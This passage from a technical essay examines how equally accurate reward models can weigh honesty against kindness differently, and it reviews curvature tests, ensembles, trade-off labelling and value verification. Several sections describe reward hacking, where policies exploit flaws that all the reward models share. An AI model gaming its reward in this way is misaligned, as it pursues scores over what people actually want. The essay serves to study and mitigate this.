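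Normalising the scores removes this protection. If a developer rescales A's scores to a variance of one at ρ = −0.8, the shifts at λ = 1 grow from +0.55 and −0.35 to +0.96 and −0.61.

### When a difference in weights changes behaviour

A and B can produce different behaviour only if the policy's responses to the same prompt vary in both honesty and kindness. If the responses differ in honesty but are all equally kind, A raises honesty by 0.75/λ and B by 0.25/λ, so a developer could get the same policy from either reward model by changing λ. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about behaviours that are either present or absent. If the starting policy shows a behaviour with probability p, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p). Before normalisation, the same difference in average exponentiated score therefore shifts a behaviour about 25 times less when p is 1% than when p is 50%.

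The variation also has to include trade-offs between values. A developer can check for them by sampling many responses to each prompt, labelling their honesty and kindness, and computing the correlation separately for each prompt. A correlation across prompts could be misleading, because medical questions might get honest but cold answers while requests for praise get warm but evasive ones, even if honesty and kindness go together among the answers to each prompt.

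The amount of optimisation also matters. At ρ = −0.8, the policies trained on A and B differ by 0.9 on each value when λ is 1, but by only 0.09 when λ is 10. Similarly, best-of-n selection changes behaviour less with two candidates than with 64. A developer who optimises lightly can therefore tolerate a wrong weighting that would cause serious trouble under stronger optimisation.

Finally, the correlation has to stay positive throughout training. In the normal calculation it does, because training moves the averages but leaves ρ unchanged. But once a real policy has made its replies about as honest and kind as it can, the remaining choices may lie along a curve like McClelland's, where one value improves only at the expense of the other. Agreement among Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models fell during reinforcement learning, which fits this account but may have had other causes. A developer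 would therefore have to check the correlation in responses from partly trained policies as well as from the starting policy.

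## Predicting the divergence from the flatness of the fit

Most developers train a single reward model, so they can't observe how another model with the same accuracy would have scored new responses. They may be able to estimate the difference from how the training loss changes around their model. If the loss barely rises when honesty gains weight and kindness loses it, training could have settled on quite different weightings. Models with those weightings will score new responses very differently only if the responses trade honesty against kindness. For a weighted sum of known features, a developer can calculate both how flat the loss is and how much the scores could differ as a result. For a neural reward model, the calculation relies on approximations and leaves out some causes of differences in scores.

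### The cost of changing the weights

At the best-fitting weights the loss has no slope, so the cost of a small change comes from the curvature. If Δ is the list of changes to the weights, then

extra loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the curvature matrix introduced earlier, the average of p(1 − p)ddᵀ over the training pairs. Here p is the predicted probability of the observed choice and d the list of feature differences. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model considers a pair evenly matched and only 0.045 when the score gap is three. Close pairs therefore do most to pin down the weights. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that inattention weakens this effect quadratically, so people who respond to only half of the true score gap supply at most a quarter of the information per label. The curvature at given weights does not depend on which response a person chose, as *Alternative Strategies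 for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes. A developer can therefore compute it for pairs that nobody has labelled yet.

In the two-value example at ρ = 0.8, each diagonal entry of H is 0.157 and each off-diagonal entry is 0.115. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.0027 and leaves every ranking unchanged. Moving from the people's weighting to reward model A's increases the loss by about the same amount (0.0026, as calculated earlier) but reverses some rankings.

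Some researchers leave out the factor p(1 − p). Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty about the weights with the plain covariance of the feature differences, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, does the same to save computation. In the example, leaving out the factor makes the steep direction appear nine times as steep as the flat one, when the true ratio is about six and a half.

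### The set of weightings that fit almost as well

If a developer tolerates an extra loss of up to ε, the Rashomon set consists, to a close approximation, of the weightings for which

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ε

This condition describes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is longest where the loss is flattest. With ε set to 0.0026 at ρ = 0.8, it is an ellipse centred on the people's weighting, with A and B at the ends of its long axis. At one end of the short axis both values have a weight of 0.60, and at the other both have a weight of 0.40.

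The ellipsoid is exact for linear models trained on squared error (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, *ElliCE*, 2026) but approximate for the log loss. The true set for logistic regression, the type of model used here, is convex but has no simple formula (*Variable Importance Clouds*, 2019). The approximation can be good. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) fitted an ellipsoid to the near-optimal models for a credit dataset and had to enlarge it by only about 5% to cover the true set.

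Psychologists found the same geometry while studying the flat maximum. *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) showed that with three or more predictors, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite class with exactly the same error. Waller called the sets in such a class "fungible", and they all lie on the surface of one ellipsoid. *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights* (Waller and Jones, 2009) gave methods for finding the sets whose direction differs most from that of the best-fitting weights.

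A worked example from UCLA shows how much the weights can vary if we accept a slightly worse fit. It predicts 200 students' writing scores from their reading, mathematics and science scores, and the best weights explain 46.7% of the variance. The example then allows that figure to fall by half a percentage point and draws 200 sets of weights from the resulting class.

| Weighting | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
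|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Most weight on reading | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Least weight on reading | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

One weighting gives reading twice as much weight as science, and another gives it much less weight than science. Yet each weighting's predictions correlate at 0.995 with those of the best fit.

The logistic version is the appropriate one for preference data. Jones (2013) developed it in *Fungible weights in logistic regression* and tested it on samples from 64 simulated populations. How strongly the predictors were related to the outcome determined the size of the set of fungible weights. The set's shape depended on the correlations among the predictors and on how the true weights lined up with them. The number of predictors made no appreciable difference.

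The tolerance ε can be practical or statistical. A developer can set a practical tolerance at the loss in fit that nobody would notice on a benchmark, to find out how different a model could be while still passing the usual tests. A statistical tolerance depends on the amount of data and is used to find out which weights the data leave open. With two weights and n training pairs, the usual 95% confidence region corresponds to an ε of about 3/n. For 1,000 pairs that is 0.003, which leaves both A and B inside the region. For 100,000 pairs the region is a tenth as wide, and honesty's weight must lie between about 0.47 and 0.53.

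### The largest disagreement on a single pair

Let x be the list of feature differences in a new pair. Changing the weights by Δ changes the pair's score gap by Δᵀx. To find the largest change the ellipsoid allows, write u for H^(1/2)Δ, which turns the ellipsoid into a sphere. The limit on the loss becomes a limit of √(2ε) on the length of u, and the change in the gap becomes uᵀH^(−1/2)x. This product is largest when u and H^(−1/2)x point the same way, so

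largest change in the gap = √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

Turbal and colleagues prove this formula, and *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives an equivalent one for additive models. If the fitted gap is larger than the formula's value, every weighting in the ellipsoid ranks the pair the same way.

Among the short-story replies, the warm and accurate one leads the brusque and false one by 1.0. With ε again at 0.0026, the formula limits the change in this gap to 0.22, so no weighting in the set reverses the order. The blunt and evasive replies are tied under the people's weighting, and their gap can move by 0.50 in either direction, with A and B at the extremes.

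An unweighted measure of distance would miss this difference, because the feature-difference vectors (1.2, 0.8) and (1, −1) have almost the same length, 1.44 and 1.41. Only the curvature shows that the training pairs constrain the first direction much better than the second.

### A test for a new set of responses

A developer usually wants to know about a whole distribution of responses, such as those a policy writes after some training. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over new pairs, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. The average squared change in the score gap is then ΔᵀMΔ. Its largest value within the ellipsoid is 2ε times the largest μ that solves

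Mv = μHv

Here μ is a generalised eigenvalue and v is its eigenvector. v is the change in weights that produces the most disagreement on new pairs for a given loss of fit on the training pairs. To run the test, a developer would label the value-relevant features of the training pairs and of the new responses, compute both matrices, and use v to identify which values trade off against each other.

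Each step is standard, but no published study appears to have applied the test to the weights that reward models give to values. The figures in the table are original calculations for the two-value example. All training uses ρ = 0.8, and only the new pairs change. The "trade-off" direction adds weight to honesty and subtracts the same amount from kindness, while the "scale" direction raises both weights equally.

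| ρ in the new pairs | μ, trade-off | μ, scale | Typical change in gap from the people's weighting to A | Typical gap under the people's weighting | Pairs that A and the people rank differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0 | 23.8 | 3.7 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 15% |
| −0.8 | 42.9 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 31% |

Here "typical" means the square root of the average square. The variance of the new pairs along the trade-off direction is 1 − ρ, so it rises from 0.2 to 1.8 as ρ goes from 0.8 to −0.8. The average squared disagreement therefore grows ninefold, even though the reward models don't change. The people's score gaps also shrink, and at ρ = −0.8 the typical disagreement is larger than the typical gap. If r is the typical disagreement divided by the typical gap, the share of pairs ranked differently is arctan(r)/π, which matches the agreement rates calculated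 earlier from correlations.

In the first row, the largest eigenvalue on pairs like those in training belongs to the scale direction, and a change of scale reverses no rankings. A developer should therefore remove the component of v along the fitted weights before treating a large eigenvalue as a warning about values.

Two theoretical papers use close variants of this test. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a "relative condition number", which compares the spread of features in new and old data direction by direction, to bound the performance of policies trained on a linear reward model. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected extra loss on new data is proportional to the sum of the generalised eigenvalues divided by the number of training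 examples. They use the new data's curvature matrix in place of M. In the example, this sum is 2 when the new pairs resemble the old ones and about 10.6 when ρ falls to −0.8, so the extra log loss is about five times larger.

Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method of learning from the same examples does better by more than a constant factor. Giving more weight to the few training pairs that resemble the new ones would not recover the missing information. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights describes people's choices correctly and that the loss has a single minimum.

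### Local ensembles

A neural network has no short list of features, but the gradient of its prediction can take the place of x. For any input, this gradient lists how much the prediction would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, built a test on this idea well before anyone applied it to reward models. They computed the directions in which the training loss curves most sharply and removed those components from an input's gradient. The length of what remains is the input's score, and a high score means that the prediction depends on directions the training data constrain only weakly.

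The ellipsoid formula divides each component by its curvature, so it becomes infinite when the curvature is zero. This happens at ρ = 1, for instance, where the data don't constrain the trade-off between honesty and kindness. A local ensemble score still works there, and would be 1.41 for the blunt and evasive replies and 0.28 for the other pair.

Madras and colleagues tested whether the score predicts actual disagreement between networks. On each of four small datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, then compared each test input's average score with the spread of the networks' predictions. The correlations were 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the age of abalone, and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes. One network's curvature therefore helps predict how much networks trained with other seeds would disagree, though for diabetes it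 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

Madras and colleagues ran a harder experiment that resembles the exact tie between honesty and kindness. They trained image classifiers on celebrity photographs in which the label always matched a second attribute. For example, everyone labelled male wore glasses and nobody else did. They then tested whether the score could pick out photographs that broke the match. The last three columns of the table give the chance that such a photograph scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

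| Label and matching attribute | Error, match intact | Error, match broken | Network's own lack of confidence | Local ensembles, from predictions | Local ensembles, from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 3% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Attractive, glasses | 1% | 90% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

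The error rates show that the networks had learned to recognise the glasses or the hat. The training data gave no basis for choosing between label and accessory. The score should detect this situation, but neither version of the score did so reliably. The loss-based version did best on the first row, where checking the network's confidence worked almost as well. Madras and colleagues suspected that some of the networks had not trained close enough to a minimum for the method to apply.

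Scale is another obstacle. The classifiers had 1.37 million weights, and the method stored 3,000 directions, each with one number per weight. Doing the same for a reward model with 8 billion weights would mean storing 24 trillion numbers. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, applied the method to a network with only about a thousand weights. They also describe the general problem that nearly all of a trained network's curvatures are close to zero and a few are slightly negative. A negative curvature means the loss is still falling in that direction, so no ellipsoid surrounds the model.

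### Curvature methods for reward models

Work on reward models mostly avoids these problems by freezing the network and analysing only its last layer. The hidden representation has 4,096 entries, so H has about 17 million, which is easy to handle. Researchers then usually turn the ellipsoid into a probability distribution with the Laplace approximation, which treats the weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the total curvature. For 1,000 pairs at ρ = 0.8, the score gap between the blunt and evasive replies has a standard deviation of 0.22 under this approximation, compared with 0.10 for the other pair.

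Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label the training pairs for a small one. When the small model picked the best of very many responses, the gold model's scores for its picks began to fall. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each response's score reduced the decline. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) used a last-layer version of the approximation to decide which comparisons to ask people about.

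*RewardUQ* compared a last-layer Laplace method with three kinds of ensemble, using base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets. It measured their accuracy, calibration and how often they were confidently right or wrong on RewardBench. The Laplace method did best in most settings, but not on UltraFeedback. The starting model also had a large effect. Methods that froze the network did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, since they can't improve a poor hidden representation.

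The comparison attaches an uncertainty to each response separately and counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A test of value weights would need the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, because two responses may share many features whose weights are poorly known, and those features cancel when the responses are compared.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking about rankings. Policy training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of a group of responses to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. They calculate the smallest change in the reward model's last layer that would move a response across the average, then give less influence to responses that need only a small change. On two standard tasks, this usually produced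 better policies than the alternatives.

They also ran a simulation in which a learned reward and the true reward were weighted sums of the same six features. The two agreed on three of the weights, but the learned reward gave the other three features a weight of 0.4 instead of the true −0.1. Two of the eight possible responses relied entirely on those three features. Ordinary training converged on these bad responses, while the adjusted method avoided them.

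That is a disagreement about weights, but flatness didn't predict it. The main method measures changes to the last layer by their plain length and doesn't use the training pairs, because developers who download a reward model often lack its data. It caught the two bad responses because their features were unusual. Ono and colleagues describe how the curvature matrix could replace plain length, but the simulation doesn't test that version. They also prove that, to a first approximation, analyzing only the last layer never makes a ranking appear more fragile than analyzing the whole network, so last-layer results are optimistic estimates of robustness.

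The best evidence that a last-layer ellipsoid can predict the results of retraining comes from outside language models. Turbal and colleagues studied how to advise people rejected by an algorithm, for example for a loan, on what they could change to get a different decision. They chose changes that would succeed under every model in the ellipsoid, then retrained small neural networks with new seeds. On a credit dataset, all of the advice still worked under every retrained network, compared with 83% for one rival method. However, their advice required somewhat larger changes than the rival's. They had also tuned the size of the ellipsoid to get robust advice, so the result supports its shape more than its size.

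None of these studies tests whether curvature predicts which values two equally accurate reward models will weigh differently. The reward model studies measure overall quality, calibration or the benefit of cautious training. A method could do well on all of those by recognising gibberish, even if it couldn't flag a trade-off between honesty and kindness.

### What the curvature leaves out

The analysis starts from one trained model, but reward models built on different base models don't lie near the same optimum. Their hidden representations have different entries, so a change in one model's weights has no counterpart in the other's. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, curvature in the last layer could at best have predicted the disagreement between reward models that shared a pretraining run, not the larger disagreement between those from different runs. Computing H from labelled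 features such as honesty and kindness partly avoids this problem, because H then describes what the preference data constrain, whatever the base model. But it can't show which weighting each base model would favour in the directions the data don't constrain.

Good solutions can also lie far apart. The explicit and implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics did almost equally well on familiar pairs, but no small adjustment turns one type into the other, so an ellipsoid around either would not contain the other. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture several distinct solutions, whereas ensembles of separately trained networks can.

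Very confident reward models cause a different failure. If a model ranks every training pair as labelled with a gap of about 10, p(1 − p) is roughly 0.00005 and all the curvatures are close to zero. Every direction then looks flat, even those on which the data are clear. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of H, but the answer in the flattest directions then depends mainly on that constant. It is better to rescale the scores first, using held-out pairs, so that the predicted probabilities match how often people agree.

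The analysis has no direction for a value that nobody measured. Suppose a developer labels honesty but not kindness. The test would predict that the reward models agree about two equally honest replies, even if one is gentle and the other cruel. It would also overstate how well the data determine honesty's weight. In the example, the curvature is 0.157 when kindness is left out, but only 0.073 when kindness is free to adjust. The last layer of a neural model includes many unlabelled features, but it still lacks any value that the representation fails to encode. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that confidence bounds for linear rewards don't automatically apply when the whole network is trained. It adds that if the features can't express the true reward, the resulting error may persist however much data a developer collects.

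Finally, the fit can be steep around the wrong weight. If labellers consistently preferred flattering replies, the data would determine the weight on flattery precisely, and equally accurate models would agree on it. The ambiguity about people's defaults and attention in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* can hide such a problem. An analysis that treats both as unknown has flat directions, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry analysis leaves them out and gives a well-determined weight.

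### Disagreement and harm

We could predict the disagreement perfectly and still not know whether it would cause harm. The matrices H and M can show that A and B will rank many new replies in opposite orders, but not which model is mistaken, because the matrices are the same whether the right weighting is A's, B's or the people's average. They also treat score gaps of the same size alike, so a disagreement over how warmly to greet a user counts as much as one over whether to mention a drug's side effects.

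The harm also depends on how much people lose when the wrong response scores higher, and on whether the policy produces such responses often enough to learn from them. A developer can therefore use a large eigenvalue to identify which trade-off to ask people about, but the answer has to come from those people.

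## How to narrow the choice of weighting

When preference data don't determine how to weigh honesty against kindness, a developer can settle the weighting in several ways. Some methods reveal how people weigh the two values, some average over the weightings that training happens to produce, and others impose a chosen weighting.

### Asking about trade-offs

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons in which values conflict. In the two-value example, the ordinary training pairs have ρ = 0.8, so the feature differences have a variance of only 1 − ρ = 0.2 along the flat direction, in which honesty gains weight and kindness loses it. Pairs from a set with ρ = −0.8, most of which are trade-offs, have a variance of 1.8 along the same direction. If they make up a tenth of the dataset, the average is

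0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36

The variance of the estimated balance between the two values is inversely proportional to this figure, so the variance falls by about 44% with no additional labels. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures, including one where ρ is exactly one for the ordinary pairs.

| Share of pairs with ρ = −0.8 | Information along the flat direction, other pairs at ρ = 0.8 | Variance of the estimate, relative to no such pairs | Information along the flat direction, other pairs at ρ = 1 |
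|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 93% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 56% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.90 |

The last column shows the effect on an exact tie. Replacing 100 of 1,000 pairs determines the balance almost as well as 1,000 ordinary pairs do at ρ = 0.8.

These figures leave out the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature matrix. Including it makes the remedy look slightly better, because p tends to be closer to 1/2 for trade-off pairs. The variance then falls by 49% in the 10% mixture, and the chance that 1,000 pairs give weights as far apart as A's or B's drops from about 2% to about 0.1%.

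In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the full matrix to choose which pairs to label. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the set of pairs that maximises the matrix's determinant. The determinant is the product of the curvatures along the matrix's main directions, so a given amount of new information raises it most in the direction that has the least. For the mixtures in the table, the rule would make about half the pairs trade-offs. A label comparing the blunt reply with the evasive one gives about 32 times as much information about the balance between honesty and kindness as a label comparing the warm, accurate reply with the brusque, false one.

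Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting which pairs to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and three language models. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. But existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would label the selected pairs reliably. The rule also selected pairs using unnamed features from a network's last layer, and nothing directed it towards conflicts between values.

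Some developers do the opposite and remove conflicts from their data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice in image generation of producing new images until the preferred one is better on every dimension. Every positive weighting ranks such a pair as labelled, so the optimiser and the base model alone determine which weighting the reward model learns.

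Researchers can write scenarios that force a trade-off between values. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) presents a dataset of dilemmas in which each option is meant to serve one side of a value conflict. Annotators checked 200 of the scenarios and confirmed that nearly every option served only one side.

#### What the answers mean

People may answer trade-off questions less reliably than easy ones. If they answer a quarter of the trade-off pairs at random, the variance in the 10% mixture falls by about 29% instead of 44%, even if the analysis accounts for the random answers. If the analysis doesn't account for them, the random answers also make the two estimated weights more similar, which could hide a real preference for honesty.

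*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an idea of how unstable such judgments can be. It examined how harmful people rated pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent. About 71% of the ratings were consistent, and 17% differed excessively. For one pair about a nuclear reactor, the average ratings were 80 and 65. These were ratings of single prompts, so they don't measure how reliably people choose between honesty and kindness.

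A different problem is that pooled labels can hide disagreement between labellers. Suppose half the labellers hold A's weighting and half hold B's. The first half choose the blunt reply 62% of the time and the second half 38%, for an average of 50%. A group who all weigh the two values equally would produce the same figure. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn a compromise that none of the labellers holds, and a developer could detect this only by recording who gave which answer.

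The result also depends on who the labellers are and what instructions they receive. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The paper also reports that OpenAI chose labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Trade-off data can therefore identify a weighting that people hold, but only the average weighting of the people the developer recruited.

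No one knows how many trade-off pairs a neural reward model would need. Largely closing the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 ordinary pairs, and no published experiment appears to have used a smaller set of targeted pairs.

### Testing a finished model with a few questions

A developer with several finished reward models may want to know which of them weigh values acceptably. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short test that an agent passes only if its values match the tester's. They worked with simulated robots, but their geometric reasoning applies to any weighted sum.

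Each question rules out half of all possible weightings. If the test requires response 1 to score higher than response 2, an acceptable weighting must satisfy

w₁ × (honesty difference) + w₂ × (kindness difference) > 0

On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, the weightings that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more values, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is a half-space. A weighting passes the whole test if it lies where all the half-spaces overlap.

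With two values, the overlap is a wedge with only two edges, so two well-chosen questions can narrow the weighting as much as any larger set. Brown and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find and remove the redundant questions. A choice between the warm, accurate reply and the brusque, false one would be redundant, because every positive weighting ranks them the same way.

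Suppose the tester will accept any weighting in which neither value counts more than 1.5 times as much as the other. Two questions are enough:

| First response vs second | People's weighting: gap | Model A: gap | Model B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 more honest, 1 less kind | 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.375 |
| 1 less honest, 1.5 kinder | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.875 |

The first response must win both times. The people's weighting passes, A fails the second question and B fails the first.

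In one of the robot experiments, on a small island map, two questions were enough to verify any robot. One tested whether the robot preferred reaching its goal to continuing to walk, and the other whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water. In a driving simulation, a simulated person answered 100 questions about which manoeuvre was better. One of the resulting tests used six of those questions and classified every reward function in the evaluation correctly. A pilot with real people's answers produced a test that was 72% accurate.

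The guarantee for the island test rests on three assumptions: the robot's reward is a weighted sum, the robot and the tester use the same features, and the robot acts to maximise its reward. A reward model doesn't act, so the third assumption isn't needed. A tester can even do without the pass-or-fail questions and solve for the weights from the score gaps. Model A's gaps on the two short-story pairs give

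w₁ − w₂ = 0.5

1.2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.1

so w₁ is 0.75 and w₂ is 0.25. The first two assumptions are the weak ones, because a neural reward model's weights can change from one kind of prompt to another and the tester's labels for honesty and kindness may be wrong. A pass on short-story questions says little about medical ones.

The questions that separate acceptable weightings from unacceptable ones are also hard for people to answer. When the gap between two responses' scores is 0.25, people pick the higher-scoring one only 56% of the time, so the tester would need about 260 answers to each question for the majority to be two standard errors from an even split. When people's values have to be estimated from their choices, Brown and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose estimated gap is below a threshold. That makes the answers more reliable but lets more lopsided weightings pass.

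Verification compares a model with a weighting that the tester has already chosen or learned by asking people. It can reject A and B, but producing a better model requires another round of training.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. The average of A and B gives honesty and kindness 0.5 each, which matches the people's weighting only because A and B have equal and opposite errors. If the base model encodes honesty strongly, the two models might instead have honesty weights of 0.9 and 0.75. Their average, 0.825, is further from the people's weighting than 0.75 is.

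Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from their 25 reward models. In some ensembles the members came from different pretraining runs, and in others they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. With the largest reward models and average scores, best-of-n selection produced summaries that beat the starting policy's at these rates, as judged by a still larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
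|---|---|
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| One (average) | 85.3% |

During reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the scores used in training kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

Pretraining the ensemble members differently probably helps because they then encode the same features differently, so some of their biases cancel in the average. But all the members learned from the same preference pairs, so averaging doesn't remove any sampling error in those pairs.

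An ensemble also doesn't correct errors that all its members share. Besides the growth in length and lists, Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries copied much more from the original post. After training with an ensemble, the longest string of characters shared by summary and post doubled in length, although the preference data favoured copying only slightly. When they trained policies for factual accuracy in a separate task, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. They suggest that an ensemble's members disagree about close comparisons but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

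#### Cautious ways of combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared three ways of combining five reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n selection, the ensembles improved final performance by up to about 30% over single reward models, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, heavy selection on the mean eventually made the results worse, but heavy selection on the lowest score or the penalized mean did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent the same decline.

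The five reward models differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of people for both the training labels and the final evaluation. This may partly explain why the results look better than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences.

The cautious rules also change the values in the score. For A and B, the lowest score works out as

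0.5 × (honesty + kindness) − 0.25 × |honesty − kindness|

This rule takes the people's weighting and adds a penalty for imbalance that no labeller asked for. Relative to the midpoint between the two replies, the blunt reply scores 0.5 on honesty and −0.5 on kindness, and the evasive reply scores the reverse. The rule gives each of them −0.25. A third reply that scores −0.2 on both values would get −0.2 and rank above both, even though people would score it 0.2 below them.

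Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a zero point. Each reward model can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt. This is harmless when a developer averages scores, but it can change which score is lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

#### How much independent evidence an ensemble holds

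More recent work explains how shared errors limit an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each score as the true quality of the response plus an error. If m models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of c, then

variance of the average error = variance of one error × [1/m + c(m − 1)/m]

If c is zero, four models cut the variance to a quarter, but if c is one, they don't reduce it at all. In an audit of public reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The formula puts the corresponding error correlation at about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

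Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal the part of the error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error. The scores stay the same, so comparing them can't distinguish the two cases. If every member gives honesty too much weight, they will agree, and only outside evidence, such as people's answers, can expose the mistake.

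They also tested six ways of combining five reward models to pick from 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. The five together chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, but no method clearly beat the plain mean. Differences were hard to detect because the model writing the attempts was right only 3% of the time. Trade-offs between values may also lack the kind of correct answers that mathematics problems have.

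*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly an ensemble's average approaches the true reward when its members are independent draws around that reward. Real reward models may not meet this condition, even if they come from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of models from four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but the policy still found exploits that worked on all four.

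An ensemble of reward models averages over the weightings that its training procedure tends to produce. This average matches people's actual weighting only if the procedure's errors cancel out.

### Supervising the reasons as well as the choice

A preference label records which response won but not why. If labellers also reported that a response won because it was more honest, their explanation would help separate honesty from kindness even when the two always occur together.

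Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a reward model to give reasons. RightDiff is a language model that compares two responses in writing before it gives a verdict. It lists their differences, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria and judges both responses by them. During reinforcement learning, its reward is

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (how fully its reasons match the reference reasons)

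Because of the multiplication, a correct verdict gets no reward if none of its reasons match. Two further rules prevent the model from inflating the match score by listing many differences or by making one vague statement that fits everything.

Chen and colleagues compared this with training that rewarded only the verdict. The last three columns of the table use a test set of pairs that human annotators agreed on. "Wrong reasons" is the share of verdicts that were correct but that the reference reasons did not support.

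| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Accuracy, human-agreed pairs | Reference reasons found | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then reward for verdict and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

The models in the last two rows score less than a point apart on RewardBench, but one was right for the wrong reasons about five times as often as the other. Their accuracy differed much more on RM-Bench, which includes responses whose style could mislead a reward model. Rewarding only the verdict also made the reasons worse than they had been after imitation.

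A large Qwen model, rather than people, wrote the reference reasons for training, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that led to the labeled verdict. A newer Qwen model wrote the reasons for the test set. In an exact tie, a reason based on honesty and one based on kindness would both lead to the right verdict, so this filter would keep whichever kind the Qwen model tended to write.

Chen and colleagues also decided in advance that differences in factual correctness, valid reasoning and following explicit instructions are material, while differences in style are not unless the prompt asks for a style. Under that rule, a warm tone could easily count as immaterial. Even among material differences, a list of reasons doesn't show how much each one counts. When criteria conflict, the model uses its own judgment of how serious each failure is.

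RightDiff narrows the choice partly by imposing its designers' view of what should matter. The same method could help find people's own weighting if labellers supplied the reasons and answered trade-off questions about how much each reason matters.

### Stating the weights openly

The remaining option is to train a separate scorer for each value and combine the scores with stated weights, such as 50% for honesty and 50% for kindness. Anyone can then see the weights, and changing them doesn't require new preference data.

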